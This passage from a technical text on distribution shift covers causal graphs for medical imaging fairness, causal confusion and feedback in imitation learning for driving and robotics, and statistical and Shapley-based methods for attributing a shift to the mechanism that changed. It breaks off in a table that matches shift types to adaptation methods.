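Schrouff and colleagues drew a graph in which age and sex influence both the condition and the image, and the condition influences the image. They weighted the cases so that each variable's assumed causes had the same distribution in both countries, then tested whether the variable had an arrow from D. All three parts of the graph had changed. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency among patients of comparable age and sex, and the images differed even for the same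 condition, age and sex. The number of photographs per case may have contributed to the difference in images. Among women over 65 with one common type of growth, the median was three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data, although the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases.

More varied training data didn't solve the problem. Schrouff and colleagues added cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand to the American ones. In Colombia, the largest gap between age groups in the accuracy of the model's first choice fell only from 11.5 points to 11.4.

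These tests assume the arrow runs from condition to image, which is debatable here. Clinicians supplied the American labels, so by the editing test the images are at least partly a cause of the labels. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge treating the clinicians' labels as a good approximation of the true condition. Biopsies confirmed some of the Australian labels, so the origin of the labels also differed between datasets. The tests compare how often each label occurs and can't detect this difference, so someone has to know how each clinic produced its labels.

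The same paper shows that correcting a model's unfairness in the source can make it less fair in the target. In an example without images, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on general units to predict whether patients would stay in intensive care more than three days, then tested it on cardiac units, where several mechanisms differed. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was initially about 7 points in both. Adjusting the predictions to equalize error rates across ages reduced the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but increased it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. This fits their analysis, which guarantees that such a correction transfers mostly in cases where only the demographic mix changes.

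### When several shifts occur together

Recent frameworks treat combined shifts as normal. Butler and colleagues sort healthcare shifts by their origin into changes in the patients, changes in how hospitals treat, select and record them, and changes in medical definitions. These groups overlap and are meant to help people think of shifts they might otherwise miss. A development team then chooses what to predict and where the model will be used, draws the graph, checks whether enough stable information remains, and selects a method, going back to an earlier step if necessary.

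Butler and colleagues apply this to photographs of skin lesions on which clinicians have marked suspicious areas with a pen. The markings depend on the skin's appearance but also on each clinic's habits, so D has an arrow into the markings. A model may learn that markings indicate melanoma and then fail at a clinic that marks lesions differently. Different referral or biopsy practices can also link the clinic to the label, which strengthens this shortcut. They suggest digitally removing the markings from the training images, or training on images from several clinics with different habits so that the model learns to ignore the markings. Both approaches lose some useful information, because a marking also shows that a clinician found the lesion suspicious.

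*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 82 studies that combine causal reasoning with adaptation to new imaging data. It relates the methods to covariate, label, conditional and concept shift, but lists simultaneous changes in scanning protocols, annotation and disease rates as an unsolved problem. According to the survey, most studies measure only predictive performance, such as accuracy or the overlap between predicted and hand-drawn outlines. A method designed for label shift can improve accuracy even if the shift is of another kind, so a good score doesn't confirm that the researchers classified the shift correctly.

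Castro and colleagues handle combined shifts by drawing all of them in one diagram, along with the direction of prediction and any selection. The stability rule still applies to such a diagram, but it may show that no useful prediction is stable. In the dermatology study, D has arrows into age, condition and image, so no choice of inputs gives a stable prediction of the condition. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, while its developers can still change the task or the training data.

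## Imitation learning, where the learner's own policy causes the shift

In the earlier examples, something outside the model changed, such as a scanner or a disease rate. A model that acts can also change its own inputs. Imitation learning trains such a model from an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the states the expert encountered as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state.

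Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. If a car turns slightly late, it ends up nearer the kerb than the expert ever was, and the policy has no examples of how to get back. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a report on experiments in a driving simulator, therefore treats a low error on held-out demonstrations as necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

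### The graph over two time steps

Let W be the traffic scene, Y the action the expert would choose, A the action the car takes, and B a dashboard light that comes on when the car brakes. Over two time steps, the arrows are:

W₁ → Y₁ → A₁, W₁ → A₁, W₁ → W₂ → Y₂, A₁ → W₂, A₁ → B₂, D → A₁

D points into A₁ because deployment replaces the mechanism that determines A₁. The expert drives in the source, so A₁ equals Y₁ there, but the learner's policy chooses A₁ in the target. The physics of the car and the way the expert would respond to any given scene stay the same.

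P(Y₂|W₂) is stable because W₂ blocks every path from D to Y₂, and adding the light as an input doesn't change this. So if the learner's inputs include everything the expert responds to, deployment causes only a covariate shift, although here the target inputs depend on the learner's policy. But P(Y₂|B₂) can change, because conditioning on the light alone, which is an effect of A₁, opens the path D → A₁ ← Y₁ ← W₁ → W₂ → Y₂.

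### Causal confusion

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of two policies that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the policy without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The policy with the dashboard has learned to brake when the brake light on it is lit, although the light is an effect of braking. They call this mistake causal misidentification, but it is now better known as causal confusion.

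An invented example shows why a learner might rely on the light. Suppose an expert drives for 1,000 time steps and brakes in ten stretches of 20 steps each. The expert's action changes only 20 times, so repeating the previous action, which the light reveals, matches the expert in 98% of steps. Suppose a camera system correctly recognizes whether braking is necessary in 95% of steps, with independent errors.

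| Policy | Correct on demonstrations | Correct when it drives |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 95% | 95% |
| Camera and brake light | 98% | 80% |

When the light is off and the camera signals danger, the expert brakes in only 19% of cases, because starting to brake is rare. The most accurate policy on the demonstrations therefore doesn't brake in these cases. When this policy drives, the car never brakes and the light never comes on. If braking is still necessary in 20% of steps, the car should now brake in 83% of cases where the light is off and the camera signals danger.

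De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). They gave one policy the previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. A policy without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The policy with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

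They also cite results by Dequan Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far and had more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

### Choosing among candidate graphs

Their remedy is to find out which inputs the expert responds to. With n inputs, there are 2^n possible sets of causes, or about a billion for the 30 features they extracted from each Pong image. Instead of training a billion policies, they train one network, hiding a random set of its inputs at each step and indicating which ones are hidden. Choosing which inputs to leave visible then gives a policy that uses only those inputs.

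The demonstrations alone may not be enough to identify the right set of causes. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71. Once the previous state and action were known, none of the three added more than 0.03 bits. The current state follows almost entirely from the past, so even real causes look irrelevant once the past is known, which violates faithfulness.

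De Haan and colleagues therefore collect new evidence, either by asking the expert what to do in states where the candidate policies disagree most or by running candidate policies and comparing the total reward of each run. A linear regression then estimates how much each input helps or hurts, so they don't have to try every set of inputs.

When it used rewards, the method recovered most of the lost performance on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of runs. It performed as well on Pong and UpNDown as the policy trained without the extra input, and it outperformed the confused policy on Enduro. Expert queries worked on the two control tasks but not on the Atari games.

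The method also needs inputs that separate causes from distractions. Mixing the MountainCar inputs with a random rotation lowered the score from −137 to −145 after 30 runs, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries (higher is better). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had added the distracting input by hand in every test. It studies a more natural case, the "copycat problem", in which a policy receives a history of observations and can infer the previous action from it.

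### Feedback as a competing explanation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures are not really about causality. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, but in their experiments the learner observes every relevant variable, so P(Y|X) is the same whether we observe X or set it by intervention. Ordinary cloning would recover the expert's policy given a flexible enough model and unlimited data covering all states.

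On this account, the learner fails because it has too little data or too simple a model, and feedback magnifies its errors. If a driving policy brakes by mistake, its next input shows that the car has just braked, so it brakes again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step.

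With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, independent errors would give 0.1 mistakes on average, while the worst-case bound is 10. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the previous one, so an error lasts until another error reverses it. The expected number of mistakes in that example is 4.7.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the table, C is the largest ratio, over all states, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over.

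| Regime | Learner can represent the expert's policy | Expert visits the learner's states | Limit on extra cost of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | none, once ε reaches zero |
| Goldilocks | no | yes | the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | no | not all of them | T²ε |

For the Goldilocks regime, "Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" proposes running the learner in a simulator to see which states it visits, then giving more weight to demonstrations from those states. These are importance weights, but they need recomputing as the policy changes. The support condition here is that C is finite. The paper proves that good weights reduce the extra cost to about uTε, but it reports no experiments with the method because the standard benchmarks left too little room for improvement.

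Cloning alone did well on those benchmarks, scoring 3,258 on Hopper compared with the expert's 3,554. Adding the previous action made little difference on MountainCar but lowered the average score on Walker2d, a simulated walking task, from 5,349 to 4,451. Scores varied widely between runs, so the drop is weak evidence that adding the action hurts performance. Spencer and colleagues also report that longer training and different models gave reasonable results in some tasks where de Haan and colleagues had seen cloning fail.

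### What separates the two explanations

In both accounts, a learner can rely on a cue that stops working once the learner takes control, but the accounts differ on whether P(Y|X) itself changes. In the braking example, P(Y|X) changes from 19% to 83% because the camera captures the scene imperfectly. With a perfect camera, the light would add no information and the best policy would ignore it. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden cause would hurt performance even with unlimited data.

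Adding demonstrations is therefore a useful test, and simulators can now supply an unlimited number. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies for a simulated robot arm on a constant stream of new demonstrations. Policies that also received the previous 24 states predicted the expert's actions better but could perform worse at the task. A shortage of demonstrations can't explain this. Park and Levine suggest that the policies may copy the previous action, or that a longer input can differ from the training data in more ways, but they leave the question open. The result doesn't refute the feedback account, because even unlimited demonstrations may omit states that only the learner reaches.

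Another of their experiments supports this. They gave policies the same information but scaled the inputs differently. The policies had nearly identical errors on demonstrations but different success rates. Errors on states the policies had reached themselves predicted success better.

Real robots have the same problem with history. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers without opening the same one twice. Their method uses a vision-language model to pick out a few key past moments, such as when a drawer was opened.

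| Success rate | Current images only | Full history | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers | 11% | 0% | 33% |
| Serving marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Replacing a mug | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle | 7% | 21% | 56% |

Sobol Mark and colleagues blame poor coverage of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. On the mug task, adding demonstrations at first made the full-history policy worse, but with enough demonstrations the policy caught up with the key-moments method. This result fits the feedback account better than the hidden-cause account.

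They also tried to make a network learn the right variable. A simulated robot had to enter a password, so they trained the network to report how many buttons it had already pressed. This made its count more accurate on the expert's runs, but on its own runs the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the robot's success rate from 56% to 19%. Knowing which variable matters isn't enough if the network infers it from cues that hold only in demonstrations.

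### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects the missing data. It trains a policy on demonstrations, lets that policy act, and asks the expert what to do in each state the policy reached. It adds these states and answers to the data, retrains on everything, and repeats. In the braking example, the new data would include many steps in which the light is off, the camera signals danger, and the expert says to brake.

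With enough rounds, DAgger limits the extra cost to about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the lowest average error a single policy can achieve on the states collected. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, u is small and errors no longer compound. If one wrong turn sends the car off a bridge, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

The expert also has to be available and able to answer queries. People find it hard to say how they would steer a car they aren't controlling. DAgger can also need many queries. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, it needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach a good score with the distracting input present.

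### Experts who see more than the learner

Asking the expert helps less if the answers depend on something the learner can't see. Suppose a simulated expert knows the position of every pedestrian, and one parked van in a hundred hides someone about to step out. The expert brakes for that van and passes the other 99 at full speed, but the learner can't tell the vans apart.

The hidden pedestrian (U) is then a confounder. It influences the expert's action at both time steps, and the car's speed depends on the earlier action. Conditioning on speed opens the path D → A₁ ← Y₁ ← U → Y₂. In the demonstrations, a car that is slowing down probably has a pedestrian in front of it, but when the learner drives, the car's speed is no evidence of a pedestrian. DAgger removes this misleading association by collecting data at the learner's own speeds. The learner still can't tell which van to brake for,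 and the expert's most common action is to drive on. A driver who sees only what the learner sees should slow down for every van, but the expert never demonstrates this.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) changed the expert instead of the learner. Its simulated expert ignores pedestrians and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and keeps larger margins when turning across traffic. The same learner was trained on equal amounts of data from the old and new experts. With the new expert's data, the learner's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes. The new expert drove no better than the old one. The experiment changed both what the expert saw and how it drove, so some of the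 gain may come from the new expert's greater caution.

They also found that the target point, a point on the route given by the navigation system, misleads the learner in some situations and helps it in others. The learner tended to steer straight at this point, even through traffic. Changing the network and providing more target points reduced this tendency and raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3. But the car then strayed from its route more often, because steering toward the target point had also been bringing it back after mistakes. With these changes and a larger dataset, the learner reached 95 on Bench2Drive.

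An earlier paper, *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), attributes the problem to causal confusion from noise in the expert's driving. Its method scored 78 on the same benchmark by relying more on what the car perceives. A higher score doesn't confirm that explanation, since better supervision could help whichever explanation is right.

### Whether this counts as a distribution shift

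*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls the effect of a policy's own errors "policy-induced distribution shift". But Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, say that a change in visited states that comes only from the policy's parameters is not a distributional shift. They reserve the term for changes in one of five components:

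- the distribution of starting states
- the way states produce observations
- the way a system carries out its policy, for example after someone compresses the network to fit a smaller computer
- the way actions change the state
- the way the environment assigns rewards

They compare conditions with the same policy parameters, so replacing an expert with a learner doesn't count as a shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan similarly model shifts as interventions on the environment and keep the agent's decision separate. But if dataset shift means any difference between the joint distributions of the source and target, behavioural cloning causes one, because X has a different distribution when the learner drives.

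The narrower definition helps researchers choose a remedy. If only the policy has changed, recalibrating the sensors or remodelling the physics won't help, but demonstrations from the learner's states might. The definition also encourages researchers to test each component separately. Wibowo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which random noise in a simulated runner's observations cut its score by 84%, while noise of the same numerical size in its actions cut it by 34%. However, readers may mistakenly take "no distributional shift" as a reason to trust the error measured on demonstrations.

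Both kinds of change can happen together. If a self-driving car's brakes wear out, it stops later than before, and its policy then makes mistakes that lead to further unfamiliar states. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source of shift from such data to future research. Letting the expert drive the worn car would help, because if the same actions now have different effects, the learner's policy can't be the only cause.

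## Finding out from data which mechanism changed

When a model does worse on new data, we can find out how the joint distribution of X and Y differs between source and target if we have enough labelled data from both domains. To find out which mechanism produced the difference, we also need a causal graph, or assumptions that can take its place.

### Two ways to split the same change

As the section on conflicting names showed, the information that a labelled case carries about its domain D splits in two ways:

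I(X,Y; D) = I(X; D) + I(Y; D | X)
I(X,Y; D) = I(Y; D) + I(X; D | Y)

Both lines are identities, so they hold whichever variable is the cause. For the disease test, the last term of the second line is zero, because P(X|Y) has not changed.

That zero is evidence that the disease causes the result only if we assume that few mechanisms change at once. Even then, it may not be enough to determine the causal direction. For example, if the classes are perfectly separated, a change in class frequencies produces a zero in both lines. If both mechanisms have changed, usually neither line contains a zero.

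I(Y; D | X) is useful even without a causal direction, because it limits how accurate one model can be in both domains. Federici and colleagues measure a model's error by the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of its predictions from the true P(Y|X). They prove that the errors in the two domains add up to at least I(Y; D | X) / (1 − α), where α is the smaller domain's share of the pooled data. For the disease test with equal shares, this lower bound is 0.17 bits. A model that predicts the true P(Y|X) in the source has an error of 0.30 bits in the target.

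### Testing each distribution

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, turn this kind of split into a set of statistical tests called DetectShift. They use the KL divergence of the target from the source, which also splits both ways:

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

In bits, the disease test gives 0.53 = 0.23 + 0.30 = 0.53 + 0.

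To estimate KL(X,Y), they use a classifier to estimate the ratio of the two distributions, as in importance weighting but with both X and Y as inputs, and average the logarithm of this ratio over held-out target cases. Classifiers given only X or only Y yield KL(X) and KL(Y) in the same way, and subtracting each of these from KL(X,Y) gives the two conditional terms.

DetectShift then tests separately whether the joint distribution, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) are unchanged. If the two domains had the same joint distribution, shuffling the source and target tags would not systematically change the estimate, so the method compares the original estimate with those from many random shuffles. To test P(X|Y), it shuffles tags only among cases with the same label, which requires labels that are discrete or sorted into bins. The test of P(Y|X) relies on a fitted model of P(Y|X), so the reliability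 of its false alarm rate depends on how good that model is.

All the tests except the one for P(X) need labels from the target, and we cannot detect a concept shift from P(X) alone. If we have no target labels but roughly know the target's class frequencies, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest simulating the inputs that an unchanged P(X|Y) would produce and comparing them with the target's real inputs.

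The tests detect changes in distributions, and a change in one mechanism can change several distributions. Maia Polo and colleagues split a collection of photographs into source and target sets that differed only in class frequencies. Unless the difference was small, the tests detected changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X), but not in P(X|Y). In the paper's terms, this is covariate shift, label shift and one type of concept shift together, although in causal terms it is only a label shift.

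Another experiment used handwritten digits from one collection as the source and mixed in a growing share from a second collection as the target. The tests found changes in P(X) and P(X|Y) but no clear change in P(Y) or P(Y|X), and importance weighting improved the predictions. If the writer's choice of digit causes the image, the mechanism that changed is P(X|Y). P(Y|X) can stay nearly the same anyway, because an image almost determines its digit. The weights worked without anyone having to settle this. (Each dataset supplied only about 310 test images, so a small change in P(Y|X) could have gone unnoticed.)

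### Dividing a change among mechanisms

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that starts from a known causal graph. The method replaces the source mechanisms with the target ones, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes a quantity of interest, such as the mean of one variable.

The two hospitals from the discussion of faithfulness both have an overall complication rate of 14%. At the first, 20% of patients are old, and the complication rate is 30% for old patients and 10% for young ones. At the second, 40% are old, but the rates are lower, at 23% and 8%. Giving the first hospital the second's mix of old and young patients would raise its overall rate to 18%, while giving it the second's care instead would lower the rate to 11%.

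| Order of replacement | Effect of age | Effect of care |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | +4 points | −4 points |
| Care first | +3 points | −3 points |
| Average | +3.5 points | −3.5 points |

The effects depend on the order in which we change the mechanisms, because better care prevents more complications when more patients are old. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, removes this dependence by averaging each mechanism's effect over all orders. The contributions always add up to the total change, which is zero here, and a mechanism that has not changed gets zero. We don't need to average for the joint distribution, because the KL divergence between its old and new versions is already a sum with one term per mechanism.

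*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) also describes a rule that replaces each mechanism only once, in causal order. For the hospitals, this rule gives the first row of the table. With ten mechanisms, it needs 9 estimates instead of the 1,024 needed for Shapley values. However, it ignores how one mechanism's effect depends on which others have already changed.

Both rules need the right graph. If we drew the arrow from complications to age, the complication rate would be a mechanism of its own. That rate is 14% in both hospitals, so the method would find no change in it and would miss the better care. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that data may not identify the graph, and they leave robustness to a wrong graph for further research. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still describes the method as starting from a correctly assumed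 graph.

Sampling noise can also produce nonzero contributions for mechanisms that did not change. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether each variable is independent of D given its direct causes. If the test finds no dependence, they fit one mechanism to the pooled data, so its contribution is zero. The estimates still depend on how well the models fit. In simulations with linear mechanisms, linear regression gave contributions close to the true ones, while the errors from boosted decision trees grew with the size of the changes.

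They applied the method to US census records from 1994, with men and women as the two domains. In their graph, education influences occupation and income, and occupation influences income. Nearly all of the gap in the share earning over $50,000 came from the difference in P(occupation | education), while differences in P(education) and P(income | education, occupation) contributed almost nothing. But men and women with the same level of education often study different subjects, and the graph has no variable for subject. If subject choice explains the different occupations, the mechanism that differs is the one that determines subject, and the method can't identify it with this graph.

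### Explaining a drop in performance

A large change in a distribution may hardly affect a model, and a small one may ruin it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, therefore apply the same replacements to the model's average loss. They estimate the loss under each mixture of old and new mechanisms by reweighting source cases. The weight is a product of one ratio for each replaced mechanism:

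P_target(variable | its direct causes) / P_source(variable | its direct causes)

Finding out from data which mechanism changed requires knowing the causal graph and having measured all its variables. The mechanisms must also change independently, and each must meet the support condition.

The disease test shows how much depends on the graph. Diagnosing everyone who tests positive as ill is wrong for 15% of people in the source and 19% in the target. These are the Shapley contributions to the rise of 4 points:

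| Assumed graph | Mechanism of the cause | Mechanism of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disease → result | P(disease): +4 points | P(result given disease): 0 |
| Result → disease | P(result): −10 points | P(disease given result): +14 points |

Both rows add up to the right total, so you can't tell from the sum that one graph is wrong. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a linear model whose error rises by the same amount whether the mean of a cause Y or of a cause X has changed. They conclude that attribution requires knowing how the data arose.

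They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to four in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew the age distribution was one cause of the drop in performance. The Brier score, for which higher is worse, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data and retraining improved the score in the South by 10.8% and reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern cases, alone or merged with the original data. The experiment confirms only the attribution to age, because nobody knows the true contributions of the other mechanisms.

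On microscope images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss in tumour-detection accuracy to changes in P(X) and little to changes in P(Y|X). Zhang and colleagues assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists labelled the images by looking at them. Someone who treats the label as the disease itself would have to divide the same loss between changes in P(Y) and P(X|Y).

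### How often P(Y|X) changes

Most evidence on the frequency of shifts comes from a method that needs no graph. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare P(Y|X) across domains only on inputs that both domains contain. To do so, they construct a shared distribution of inputs:

shared(x) ∝ P_source(x) · P_target(x) / [P_source(x) + P_target(x)]

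In the earlier example with three age groups, the source has 25%, 50% and 25% of its patients in them and the target has 50%, 50% and 0%. The shared distribution is 40%, 60% and 0%. The increase in loss then has three parts:

1. the change from source inputs to shared inputs, with the source's P(Y|X)
2. the change from the source's P(Y|X) to the target's, on the shared inputs
3. the change from shared inputs to target inputs, with the target's P(Y|X)

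The first part is large if the target has more of the familiar but difficult cases. The third is large if the target has difficult cases that were rare or absent in the source. When Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment only on people aged 25 or under, the third part was the largest. When they merely over-represented young people, the first part grew.

The method can also show why an adaptation technique fails. Cai and colleagues used it to examine a network for satellite images that was trained to make source and target representations indistinguishable. Compared with an ordinary network, it lost less accuracy from changes in the distribution of the representation but more from changes in P(Y | representation), and it was no better overall.

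Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this decomposition in a large study called WhyShift. It covers five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic. Among 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, 87% owed over half of the fall to P(Y|X). (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) These are some of the pairs that the study examines in detail:

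| Data | Source and target | Fall in accuracy | Share due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income (constructed shift) | mostly younger, mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

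The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(Y|X) are again the most common type, and methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

The 87% is weak evidence of how often mechanisms change. Liu and colleagues suspect that P(Y|X) changes so often because tables leave out relevant variables, and Cai and colleagues show how this happens. They removed education from the data of a model that predicts employment. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the difference to a change in P(Y|X). People in Maryland tend to have more education, so that change came at least partly from the distribution of education, a cause missing from the data. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia's data raised the accuracy in Maryland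 to 70%.

The figure also leaves out smaller falls in accuracy, and most of the comparisons are between places. In the table's one natural comparison over time, the change is mostly in P(X). The pattern may be different for images and text. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(X) are likely to dominate in computer vision because people label different images consistently. That is plausible when the annotators see only the image, but less so when the labels come from biopsy results.

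An average can also hide a severe failure in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first looks for subgroups in which a change in P(X) or P(Y|X) greatly worsens performance, then for the variables responsible. The user must set the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline that matter beforehand, so the method can miss failures below those limits.

### Tracing shifts in deployed systems

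A broken data feed in a company's software can look just like a change in customers' behaviour. Leest and colleagues propose drawing the software and the outside world in one causal map with three kinds of view. The first shows the main parts of the system and the teams responsible for them. The second shows the steps within one part, including settings and faults that affect its output. The third shows the outside process that the data describe.

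Suppose the ranking of promotional offers shifts. An attribution method such as Shapley values, applied to the first view, might point to the customer activity data. The engineers then open the view of the data pipeline. If the attribution points to parsing errors, they have found the cause. If it points to the raw activity counts, they look for a cause outside the pipeline, such as a service outage that might have reduced activity. But if activity has changed and none of its known causes has, the engineers can't tell from the map whether a fault went undetected or an outside cause is missing from the map. The procedure also works less well when several causes contribute to the shift. Leest and colleagues present it as a proposal with a research agenda, so there is no evidence yet that it finds faults faster than engineers do by hand.

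*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) needs no causal graph because it explains something narrower, a change in a model's average prediction. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, and its average prediction depends only on the share of cases at each test that pass it. The method replaces the shares from one dataset with those from the other, one by one, and computes Shapley values to divide the change in average prediction among them. For example, one tree predicts house prices that are $60,400 higher on average in high-income areas of California than in low-income ones. Over half of this difference comes from two shares, the share of houses with more than six rooms and, among those houses, the share with more than one bedroom.

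For models made of many trees, the method explains the average prediction through a single tree, choosing the one that leaves the least unexplained, and reports that remainder. In a breast cancer model with 100 trees, the remainder ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% depending on the tree. For neural networks, the method first fits a substitute tree. A tree's splits need not reflect causal relationships, so a large contribution shows where the inputs changed but not which mechanism changed them. If only P(Y|X) changes, the average prediction stays the same and the method has nothing to explain, no matter how inaccurate the model has become.

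### Detecting hidden causes and selection from many contexts

The attribution methods above assume that no hidden common cause or selection rule distorts the mechanisms we observe. We can partly check this assumption with data from many contexts, such as different laboratories or experiments. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* uses the fact that a change in a hidden cause alters only the observed mechanisms of its effects, while a change in a selection rule also alters mechanisms further upstream (see the section on spurious correlations).

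Its algorithm, STRUBI, takes a graph of the observed variables and tests, for each variable and each pair of contexts, whether the variable's mechanism differs. It then looks for groups of variables whose mechanisms tend to change in the same contexts. If mechanisms change independently, such a coincidence points to something hidden. To decide what, the algorithm computes a ratio:

coverage = variables in the group / variables in the group and all their observed ancestors

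Selection should affect all the ancestors, giving a coverage of 1, while a hidden cause usually affects only some of them. The algorithm reports selection if coverage is at least 0.6, and confounding otherwise.

This rule needs several measured variables upstream. Suppose X causes Y and a hidden variable affects both. If we have measured nothing else, the group {X, Y} contains all its measured ancestors, so coverage is 1 and the algorithm wrongly reports selection. With one measured cause of X, coverage is 2/3, which is still above the threshold. With two, coverage falls to 1/2 and the algorithm gives the right answer.

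In simulations with 3 to 13 variables and twice as many contexts as variables, STRUBI outperformed five alternatives, and it worked about as well with a graph learned from data as with the true graph. The researchers then tried it on measurements of eleven molecules in human immune cells under various interventions. When they withheld the protein PKC, which affects several of the other molecules, the algorithm detected the confounding. When they kept only the samples with the highest 20% of PKC values and then withheld PKC, it detected the selection. It also identified six of PKC's eight ancestors in the graph they used, along with three molecules that are not ancestors in that graph.

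The main theorem covers a single hidden variable and pairs of contexts in which only that variable's mechanism changes. The method assumes faithfulness and a graph without feedback loops, and it needs enough samples in every context. Most centrally, it assumes that mechanisms change rarely and independently. If a hospital replaces its scanner and its referral policy in the same month, two unrelated mechanisms change together, and with few contexts the algorithm could mistake the coincidence for a hidden cause or a selection rule.

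## From the type of shift to the method of adaptation

With a diagnosis, or a short list of plausible ones, we can choose a method in five steps:

1. Draw the causal graph, including any hidden common causes and any rule for inclusion in the data.
2. Add an arrow from D into every mechanism that may differ.
3. List the available target data, which may be nothing, inputs alone, or inputs with some labels.
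4. Look for a quantity that is stable, or one that we can recover by combining stable quantities with the target data.
5. Choose a method that estimates this quantity.

In the Heidelberg prostate model, D points into cancer alone if only the prevalence differs in London. Suppose the London clinic has measurements for its new patients but no biopsy results yet. The distribution of the measurements given cancer is stable, so the clinic can use the measurements to recover the London prevalence and correct the model's odds. If D may also point into PSA, the clinic can refit the model on source data without PSA and apply the same correction, though this makes it somewhat less accurate.

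Practical limits can rule out methods that the graph allows. Butler and colleagues distinguish adaptive solutions, which keep learning from data after deployment, from non-adaptive ones. A hospital that is not allowed to reuse patients' records for training needs a non-adaptive solution.

### Methods for each type of shift

| Shift | Target data | Method | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
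| Covariate shift | inputs | keep the model, or reweight if it is too simple | P(Y given X) is the same, and the source covers the target | a few cases carry most of the weight |
| Label shift | inputs | estimate the class frequencies and correct the odds | P(X given Y) is the same | an estimated frequency below 0 or above 1 |
| Generalized target shift | inputs | move the classes, or use components that are stable within each class | the classes change in a restricted way | very different class frequencies fit equally well |
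| Concept shift, with an effect of the label recorded | inputs and the effect | partial invariance | the effect's mechanism is the same | estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1 |
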